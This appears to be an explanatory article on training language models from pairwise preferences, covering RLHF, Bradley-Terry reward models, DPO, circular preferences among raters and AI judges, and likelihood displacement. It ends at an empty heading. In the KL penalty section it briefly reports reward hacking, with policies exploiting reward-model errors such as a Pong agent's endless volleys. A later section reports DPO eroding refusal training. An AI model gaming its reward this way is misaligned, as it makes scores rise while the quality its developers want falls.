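# Training on pairwise preferences directly or through a Bradley-Terry reward model

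## How a language model is trained from comparisons

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and so, token by token, to each possible response to a prompt. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then usually on demonstrations, which are prompts with good answers to imitate. Next comes preference training, which uses judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people make the judgements, and RLAIF when an AI model makes them.

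Developers can use the judgements in two broad ways. They can fit a reward model, a separate network that scores one response at a time, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Or they can train the language model directly on the comparisons. The choice affects how many comparisons a developer needs and which of the judges' errors end up in the finished model.

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start of this stage of training.

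The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained it on demonstrations and then on comparisons, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Part of that gain came from the demonstrations, and the comparisons added to it.

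### What a preference record holds

A preference record consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from the public PRISM dataset in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the user prefers that answer. The label does not record the reason, which may have been the right name, the fuller answer or the note of caution.

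A preferred response may still be incorrect. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both responses may be wrong, in which case the less wrong one is preferred. Labellers often use a finer scale, such as five points from "A much better" to "B much better", but developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary label before training. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to keep the strength of the preference by requiring a wider score gap between the two responses when one was strongly preferred. The Llama 3 team dropped this requirement after seeing diminishing improvements.

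The classic evidence for collecting comparisons instead of grades comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari game players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long, and found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also had a program that knew the true reward supply either comparisons or exact reward totals, and fitted a reward model to each. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though an exact total contains more information. They attributed this to the size of the rewards, which varied so widely that predicting them was a harder problem. On the Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

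None of this involved text. For language models, the case for comparisons rests more on practice and common sense. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also cites the inconsistency of absolute ratings, and Liu and colleagues add that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had selected with a screening test, labelled the comparisons for InstructGPT. They ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so many of the labels could have been different with another labeller. Ouyang and colleagues also split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the unseen group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the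 labellers they had learned from. The reward models had therefore learned something that the labellers shared, though all the labellers worked from OpenAI's instructions.

In RLAIF, a language model labels the preferences instead of a person. Lambert reports that most of the popular public datasets for training directly on preferences are now made this way, with a strong model rating the outputs of other models. The rating model's biases, such as a tendency to favour longer answers, enter the data. The developers of the latest models have not disclosed how they balance human and AI labels.

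### From comparisons to a score

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores, which nobody observes, to choices, which the data contain. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It starts from the assumption that each item has a positive strength, and that the chance of item A beating item B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r turns this into a formula about differences:

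P(A beats B, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, a judge has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A judge prefers the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

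The Bradley-Terry model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It predicts near-certainty when the gap between scores is wide, but people make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

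Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the preferred response is 1 point lower. Training therefore adjusts the model most for pairs it ranks in the wrong order and hardly at all for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

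The network is usually a language model whose last, token-predicting layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, even where the policy had 175 billion, because larger reward models could be unstable in training. The network scores each response separately, so nine passes cover all 36 pairs from a set of nine responses. Ouyang and colleagues found that they had to keep those pairs together in one batch. When they shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, each response came up repeatedly, and the model overfitted (it learned the particular examples and not the pattern) in a single pass over the data.

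### Training the policy on the score

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, which is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference policy. To estimate this divergence, each response the policy produces is assigned the natural logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and these values are averaged. A response that has become ten times as likely contributes 2.3β to the penalty's average each time the policy produces it. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference policy.

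The KL penalty is included because the score is an estimate, and a policy that maximises an estimate will also exploit its errors. The score then rises while real quality falls, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. Christiano and colleagues found an early example when they fitted a reward model only to comparisons from the start of training. An agent they trained on it to play the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. The KL penalty limits how far a policy can move towards such behaviour, but doesn't correct the score.

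During training, the policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm compares the score with the expected score for that prompt. The difference is called the advantage. If the advantage is positive, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make the response's tokens more probable, and if it is negative, less probable, in proportion to its size. Over many thousands of batches, the policy becomes more likely to produce the kinds of response that score well.

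Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score and how they keep each step small. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains a value model to predict the reward still to come at each token. This is a fourth large network to hold in memory, beside the policy, the reference policy and the reward model. PPO keeps steps small by clipping its updates. With a 20% limit, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to updates from a batch once it has become 20% more likely than it was when the policy generated that batch.

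Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, keeps the clipping and drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 1, 1, 3 and 3 receive advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, as do four with scores of 11, 11, 13 and 13. The reward model turns comparisons into scores, and GRPO uses those scores only to compare each response with the others in its group. GRPO is especially popular for training on reasoning tasks, where a program can often check the answer. Lambert notes that many developers have turned off the KL penalty for these tasks. This may be because checked answers leave less room for exploiting errors than learned scores do.

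### Three procedures

The procedure just described is called two-stage RLHF. The developer stores labelled comparisons and fits the reward model to them. The second stage, reinforcement learning, then needs only prompts, because the reward model scores every new response. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on responses to about 33,000 prompts, and its reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons between the new policy's responses and refitting the reward model.

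Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Lambert describes it in *Lecture 6* as collapsing the two training steps into one. DPO uses the same stored comparisons and the same Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces the reward model's score with an implicit reward. This reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. Training raises the implicit reward of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, without generating new responses or using a judge. The reference policy's probabilities can be computed beforehand in a single pass over the data.

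In the third procedure, the policy generates two or more responses to a prompt during training, and a pairwise judge, normally an AI model, compares two of them and picks the better one. This procedure does not need a stored set of labelled pairs, although the developer may have used one to train the judge. In online DPO, which Lambert describes briefly, each newly judged pair is used directly in the DPO loss. Alternatively, the policy can be rewarded for its win rate, the probability that the judge prefers its responses to those of a specified opponent.

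| | Two-stage RLHF | DPO on stored pairs | Online training with a pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Labelled comparisons for the reward model, then prompts alone | Prompts, each with two responses and a label | Prompts |
| Networks in training | Reward model, then policy (and a value model under PPO) | Policy | Policy (and a value model under PPO) |
| Queries while the policy trains | Reward model, one fresh response at a time | None to any judge or reward model | Judge, two fresh responses at a time |

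Training on preferences can be "direct" in two senses. DPO is direct because it has no separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, and the trained policy still assigns every response one score. Training for win rate is more direct because it uses the preference probabilities themselves, without assuming that they come from scores. Liu and colleagues treat it as a separate family of methods, useful where assuming one score per response is too restrictive. Online DPO falls between the two because it uses fresh verdicts from a pairwise judge but trains with a Bradley-Terry loss.

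A reward model gives each response a single score, so it can score responses that nobody has ever compared. It also needs fewer queries, since scoring eight new responses takes eight, while comparing each with every other takes 28. But *Lecture 8*, from the same course as Lambert's other lectures, notes that the single score has to represent helpfulness, honesty and much else at once, and that people's preferences on complex matters can be circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A), which no set of scores can reproduce.

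Two-stage RLHF and DPO both assume that each response has a single score. They differ in two ways: RLHF uses a separate network to hold the score and trains the policy on its own fresh responses, whereas DPO has no separate network and trains on stored responses. Comparing the two methods therefore cannot test the shared assumption or separate the effects of the two differences.

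## What a single score per response can and cannot represent

When a Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, the win probabilities for A over B and B over C determine the probability for A over C. Suppose judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Both score gaps are then 1, so the gap between A and C is 2, and judges should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they actually do so 75% of the time, the model is misspecified, meaning that no set of scores can fit all three figures, however much data there is.

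### The triangle condition

The restriction is easiest to state in log-odds. The log-odds of A over B are the natural logarithm of the probability that a judge prefers A divided by the probability that the judge prefers B, so 50% gives 0 and 73% gives 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two scores. Around any three responses, each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum is zero:

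f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0, where f(A, B) = r(A) − r(B)

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) use this sum in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* to measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry form. Their measure, the triangle-curl, is the average of the squared sum over random triples of responses to the same prompt, computed from the true log-odds. Squaring keeps positive and negative sums from canceling.

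The triangle-curl is zero exactly when a Bradley-Terry representation exists. If scores exist, the sums cancel as above. Conversely, if the triangle-curl is zero, we can pick any response R and define every response's score as its log-odds against R. Because the sum around A, B and R is zero, the log-odds of A over B equal A's score minus B's, so these scores reproduce every preference. The proof assumes that no preference is certain, because a probability of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds.

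Wills and colleagues then separate this problem from the limits of the network that learns the scores. Their bound concerns the excess loss, which is the amount by which the training loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every true probability:

lowest excess loss ≤ 1/8 × network error + 1/24 × triangle-curl

A response's ideal score here is its average log-odds of being preferred to a randomly chosen response. The network error is the mean squared difference between the score gaps the network can produce and the gaps between ideal scores. Under mild smoothness assumptions, a large enough network can make this error arbitrarily small. A larger network does not change the triangle-curl, because the triangle-curl depends only on the preferences.

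They also prove that if all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl. When δ = 0.05, this lower bound is a hundredth of the triangle-curl term in the upper bound. The theory therefore shows that a larger network cannot remove the error, but gives only a rough idea of its size.

DPO has the same limit because its implicit reward also assigns one number to each response, so the differences around any triangle of responses sum to zero. Wills and colleagues derived the bounds above for DPO.

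### A consistent order that the scores reverse

Circular preferences break the triangle condition, but preferences with a consistent order can break it too. Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. This could happen if C is a copy of B with an error added, while A is written in a different style that a small majority likes. The order is A, then B, then C, but the log-odds around the triangle add up to about 2.9 (0.41 + 2.94 − 0.41) instead of 0.

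Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair gives scores of about 1.13 for A, 1.35 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first, although A beats it.

| Pair | True win rate | Log-odds | Win rate from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 0.41 | 44% |
| A over C | 60% | 0.41 | 76% |
| B over C | 95% | 2.94 | 79% |

This result follows from the loss. Raising A's score raises its predicted wins against both B and C, and the loss reaches its minimum only when each response's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times, B 135 times and C 45 times. When every pair is compared equally often, a response with more wins must have a higher score, so B comes first. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the Borda count, a long-established voting rule, gives the same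 ranking.

The scores depend on how often each pair is compared. If the dataset contains twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the scores become 1.26 for A, 1.22 for B and 0 for C, and A ranks first. If it contains no comparisons of A with B, the scores are 0.41, 2.94 and 0. These scores fit both observed pairs perfectly, and they predict that B beats A 93% of the time. Missing comparisons are normal in practice. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) note in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that datasets for reward models typically compare each response with only one other.

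Whether B's first place is a mistake depends on what the developer wants. Against an opponent chosen at random from the other two responses, B wins 67.5% of the time and A wins 60%. B is therefore the right choice for beating the alternatives in the dataset as often as possible, but a developer who wants a response that no alternative beats should choose A, which is also the game-theoretic solution. Like a reward model, DPO on equally sampled pairs favours B. With β = 0.1, the implicit-reward gap of 0.22 means that training multiplies the ratio of B's probability to A's by about nine.

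*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that log-odds split in exactly one way into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part. In this example, the cyclic part adds 0.98 to the log-odds of A over B, of B over C and of C over A. The score part outweighs it between C and A, so the overall preferences are transitive, meaning that they never run in a circle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) shows more generally that preferences can have a cyclic part and still be transitive. Huang and colleagues built a reward model with an added cyclic part, which improved results on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 1.23% for a small model.

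### What more data recovers

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes what fitting a Bradley-Terry model finds when the true preferences don't have that form. It finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. This weighting is why changing the sampling changed the winner in the A/B/C example.

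They tested the result on artificial data, where they knew the true probabilities. One set of preferences followed the Bradley-Terry form, and another departed from it but had the same best-fitting scores. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached these best-fitting scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points where the form held. Where it did not, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, because even the best-fitting scores could not reproduce the true probabilities.

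Pukdee and colleagues also show that the form must hold if, for a given prompt, the preferred response is generated independently of the rejected one. A developer could arrange this by having a strong model write every preferred response and a weak model write every rejected one. The correct score for a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the strong model to its probability under the weak one. That score may reflect the strong model's style as much as its quality, so a reward model could fit the data perfectly and still not be useful. Producing the preferred response by editing the rejected one breaks the independence, which Pukdee and colleagues treat as a sign that the form may not hold.

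### Where the violations come from

Most preference datasets pool the judgements of many raters. Even if every rater follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the pooled judgements may not. Suppose half of the raters give A, B and C scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half have no preference. In the pooled data, A beats B and B beats C 69% of the time each. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A would then beat C 83% of the time, but in the pooled data it does so only 74% of the time. This mismatch occurs even though no rater has circular preferences and the two groups do not favour opposite orders.

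When raters disagree, their pooled preferences can run in a circle. If a third of them rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 1780s. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least three raters and under its assumptions about how their preferences vary, the probability of at least one circle somewhere among the responses approaches 1 exponentially as the number of responses grows. In one case, the proof guarantees a probability of 50% only at about 6,400 responses, though the true probability may be higher.

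Pairwise labels also don't show which groups of raters produced the conflict. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the different types of rater in a pool requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairs.

A single judge can break the triangle condition by giving weight to different qualities in different comparisons. The judge might prefer A to B for honesty, B to C for helpfulness, and C to A for instruction-following. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructs such cycles from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with ratings of each response on four qualities. The four resulting datasets contain between 216 and 363 examples each. They show that real responses can have the mix of strengths needed for a cycle, but not that any judge switches between qualities this way.

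*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a language model's choices can come from several orderings that are each consistent but look incoherent when combined. A single AI judge may therefore produce the same kind of violation as a pool of people.

### What pooling costs

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines how pooling interacts with a reward model's features, the internal description of a response from which the model computes the score. It divides the excess loss into an embedding loss, which comes from features that cannot distinguish different responses, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no scores can reproduce even when the features do distinguish the responses.

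Their example uses three responses in a circle, each beating the next 67% of the time. If the features cannot distinguish the first response from the third, both must receive the same score, so the model predicts 50% for that pair, although the third beats the first 67% of the time. If the features distinguish all three, the scores can differ, but they still cannot fit all three preferences. The log-odds around the circle sum to 2.1, while score differences around a circle always sum to zero.

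Dong and colleagues measured both parts on artificial data and on three sets of human preferences: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and comparisons of chatbot answers. As the features became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, for both reward models and DPO. In the joke and sushi data, each person's preferences were consistent by construction because the pairs came from ratings or rankings, so the agreement cost there must come from combining different people's preferences.

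The total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Adding features cannot make the best possible fit worse, because a model could ignore them and keep its old scores. The higher totals at finer levels must therefore come from restrictions on the fit, imperfect fitting, or features that do not simply add detail to the coarser ones. The more reliable finding is that better features reveal conflicts that coarser features had averaged away.

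Gölz and colleagues study how much utility users can lose when their preferences are pooled. In their model, each response has a utility between 0 and 1 for each user. Users choose between responses according to a Bradley-Terry model whose score gap is k times the difference in utility, so a larger k makes them more likely to pick the response they prefer. At k = 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99% of the time. Distortion is defined as the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average utility to the trained policy's.

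If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2 (2.5 at k = 5), even with unlimited users, because win rates do not rise in proportion to utility. A small group with strong preferences and a large group with weak ones can produce 50% win rates for every pair, even when one response has a much higher average utility.

Two-stage RLHF has a worse guarantee. Without a limit on how far the policy may move, its worst-case distortion grows at least linearly and at most quadratically in k. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback, a game-theoretic method that trains for win rate, achieves the best possible guarantee in both settings.

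The exponential case again depends on which pairs the raters compared. Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C. Most users love C, like A slightly and see no value in B, while a tiny minority likes only B. Both A and B usually lose to C, but B wins slightly more often because of the minority's votes. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, B receives a higher score than A, although A has a far higher average utility. If the reference policy also almost never produces C, the KL limit prevents the policy from moving to C, so training shifts it toward B instead of A.

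This construction works only when the responses that raters compared differ greatly from those the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the two match, as they roughly do when a developer samples the compared responses from the reference policy. Their figures are also worst cases, not estimates for a typical training run.

### How often preferences run in a circle

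There is little direct evidence in this setting about whether individual people make circular choices. Huang and colleagues cite psychological research on such choices going back to 1969, but preference datasets are poorly suited to finding them. A circle can appear only if the same person judges all three pairings of three responses, and most datasets compare each response once. InstructGPT's labellers did judge several responses together, but they did so by ranking them, which rules out circles.

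AI judges are easier to test for circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because they can compare every pair. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce circles in 25% of triples. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) had two OpenAI models compare three chatbots' answers to each instruction. Gupta and Kumar (*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, 2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (*LFQA-HP-1M*, 2026) tested judges on long answers to questions, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested Llama 3 models on two public preference datasets. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports on JEV, a judge model that compared every pair among 80 responses in a political science replication.

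| Source | Judge | Intransitive share |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% of instructions |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% of instructions |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models, judging coherence | 0.8–4.1% of triples |
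| *JEV versus LLMs* | JEV | 0.8% of triples |

These rates are not directly comparable because the materials and definitions differ. The measure in *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, also counts contradictory ties, such as when a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that ties drive 85–90% of transitivity violations. Xu and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when the three chatbots were similarly good.

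*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that weaker judges are less consistent, which fits the large difference between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. But *Pair Difficulty Matters* cites evidence that consistency does not improve steadily with capability. Most of the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to the newest models.

A low average rate of circular preferences can also hide high rates on particular prompts. Gupta and Kumar compared eight summaries of each document, which form 56 triples. Between a third and two thirds of the documents had at least one circular triple, depending on the judge and the quality being judged. For one judge, 30% of the triples on a single document were circular. Averaging verdicts over many prompts can remove the circles. Xu and colleagues found none among 20 chatbots when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's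 verdicts over all instructions.

Much of this circularity looks like noise in close decisions. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing circles improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and infers that most circles are noise. Gupta and Kumar reach a similar view from a different result. They found that repairing the circles did not consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones, because there were too few to matter.

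Counting circles still understates how often the Bradley-Terry form fails, because the form restricts the strength of preferences as well as their direction. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, the preference for A over C must be at least as strong as the stronger of those two, a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. The weak version requires only that the judge prefer A to C more than half the time. JEV satisfied the weak version in 98.4% of triples and the strong version in 80.2%. About 18% of the triples therefore had a consistent order but strengths that no scores can reproduce. Some of these failures may be tiny, since the count ignores their size.

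### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, not produce accurate probabilities, because its purpose is to identify better responses. Any transformation that preserves the order, such as doubling or squaring positive scores, leaves the same response on top. As a simpler alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss, they propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a single response won or lost its comparison, and using its output as the score. They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs with six base models and two datasets, and report that the classifier is an effective alternative.

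The argument works well for best-of-n selection, where a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect which response is kept. The argument also suggests that many of the cycles in AI judgements are harmless, because putting two nearly equal responses in the wrong order matters little.

But Sun and colleagues assume that a true score exists and that raters' mistakes are noise around it. In the A/B/C example no such score exists, and the fitted scores give the wrong order, while when preferences form a cycle, no order is right.

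Reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between scores, because it maximises an average score. A policy that can move only a limited distance from the reference policy may have to choose between always giving a middling response and giving the best and worst responses equally often. If the three responses score 0, 1 and 3, the mixture is better, with an average of 1.5 against 1. If they score 0, 2 and 3, the order is the same, but the middling response is better, with 2 against 1.5. The KL penalty also makes the result depend on the size of the gaps, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels a uniform doubling, but not a change in the relative spacing of the scores.

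## How DPO trains the policy without a separate reward model

The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty has a known formula. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) solved that formula for the reward and substituted the result into the Bradley-Terry loss, which turns a loss for fitting a reward model into one for fitting the policy.

### From a reward to a loss

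Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the same probability under the reference policy. For each prompt, two-stage RLHF maximises the average of the following quantity over the policy's own responses:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

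π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. We can use this formula to rewrite the quantity being maximised as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π and π* are identical and positive otherwise, so no other policy does as well as π*.

Suppose that only two responses, A and B, are possible. The reference policy gives A 20% of the time and B 80%, their rewards are 0.2 and 0, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies A's probability by e², or about 7.39, and B's by 1, giving 1.48 and 0.80. These sum to 2.28, so the best policy gives A 65% of the time and B 35%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 means that judges prefer A only 55% of the time, but with a β this small, that is enough to more than triple A's probability.

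A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z(x). But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward, which in the example is 0.118 for A and −0.082 for B. Adding β log Z, which is 0.082, to each recovers the original rewards of 0.2 for A and 0 for B.

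Two rewards for the same prompt contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one from the other. DPO then puts the policy being trained in the place of π* and fits it to the labels:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

This substitution does not narrow the range of rewards that DPO can learn. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, such a log-ratio can express any reward function up to an added term that depends only on the prompt. That term affects neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

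For each pair, the loss needs the log-probabilities of both responses under both the policy being trained and the reference policy. Each is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The loss itself takes four lines in the code that Lambert reproduces in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

### What one training step does

A gradient step changes the parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both parts of the step have the same weight:

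weight = β × σ( implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w )

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and the σ term is 0.5. The term rises to 0.88 when the rejected response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the preferred response's, and falls to 0.12 when it is 2 lower. DPO therefore gives more weight to the pairs it gets wrong, as reward-model training does. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

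The part of a DPO step that raises the preferred response's probability and the part that lowers the rejected one's act on the same parameters. If the responses are similar, a change that makes the rejected response less likely also tends to make the preferred one less likely, so the preferred response's probability can fall overall.

### Why a preferred response can lose probability

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. With β = 0.1, the following two outcomes have the same loss:

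| Log-ratio of preferred response | Log-ratio of rejected response | Change in preferred probability | Change in rejected probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −1.5 | × 1.65 | × 0.22 | 0.598 |
| −1 | −3 | × 0.37 | × 0.05 | 0.598 |

In the second case, the preferred response's probability has fallen by almost two thirds. Probabilities sum to 1, so other responses must have gained what these two lost. The DPO loss has no term for those other responses, which may be better or worse than the preferred one.

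Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They describe it as benign when the probability moves to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones. In their simplest experiment, they trained small models on a single prompt with one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes".

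Their explanation comes from how a language model scores tokens. It multiplies an internal vector, which represents the text so far, by a vector for each possible next token. A DPO step moves the internal vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Take two-number vectors in which the first number measures negativity: (1, 1) for "No", (2, 0) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1). Moving in that direction raises the score of "Yes" by 2 units, leaves "No" unchanged and lowers "Never" by 2. If "Yes" started out more likely than "Never", "No" loses probability. The subtraction has removed the negativity that the two answers share. (Training also changes the token vectors, which this example ignores.)

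For longer responses, Razin and colleagues used the model's internal vectors to score how similar the two responses in a pair were, and trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. The preferred responses lost more probability when the pairs had more similar responses, and gained probability when the pairs had the least similar ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the losses.

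The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, on pairs of its own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose two responses were least similar raised the refusal rates. Adding a loss term for imitating the preferred responses also raised them, but by less.

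Some loss of probability on the preferred responses is normal, however. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that developers often train the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble its typical samples. Averaged over such samples, the log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence of the reference policy from the trained one, so it is negative whenever the two differ. In their experiments, the policy's win rate at first rose while the preferred responses lost probability. Razin and colleagues likewise infer from DPO's success in general instruction following that displacement there is often benign.

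Later work supports the role of similarity. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a training step that raised the probability of one response also raised the probability of its paraphrases. Lowering the probability of a rejected response could likewise lower that of a similar preferred one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tries to prevent this displacement by replacing the KL penalty with other measures of distance from the reference policy. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for direct methods. According to Lambert, its exact effect in practice is not well known.

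### Labels that leave no room for doubt

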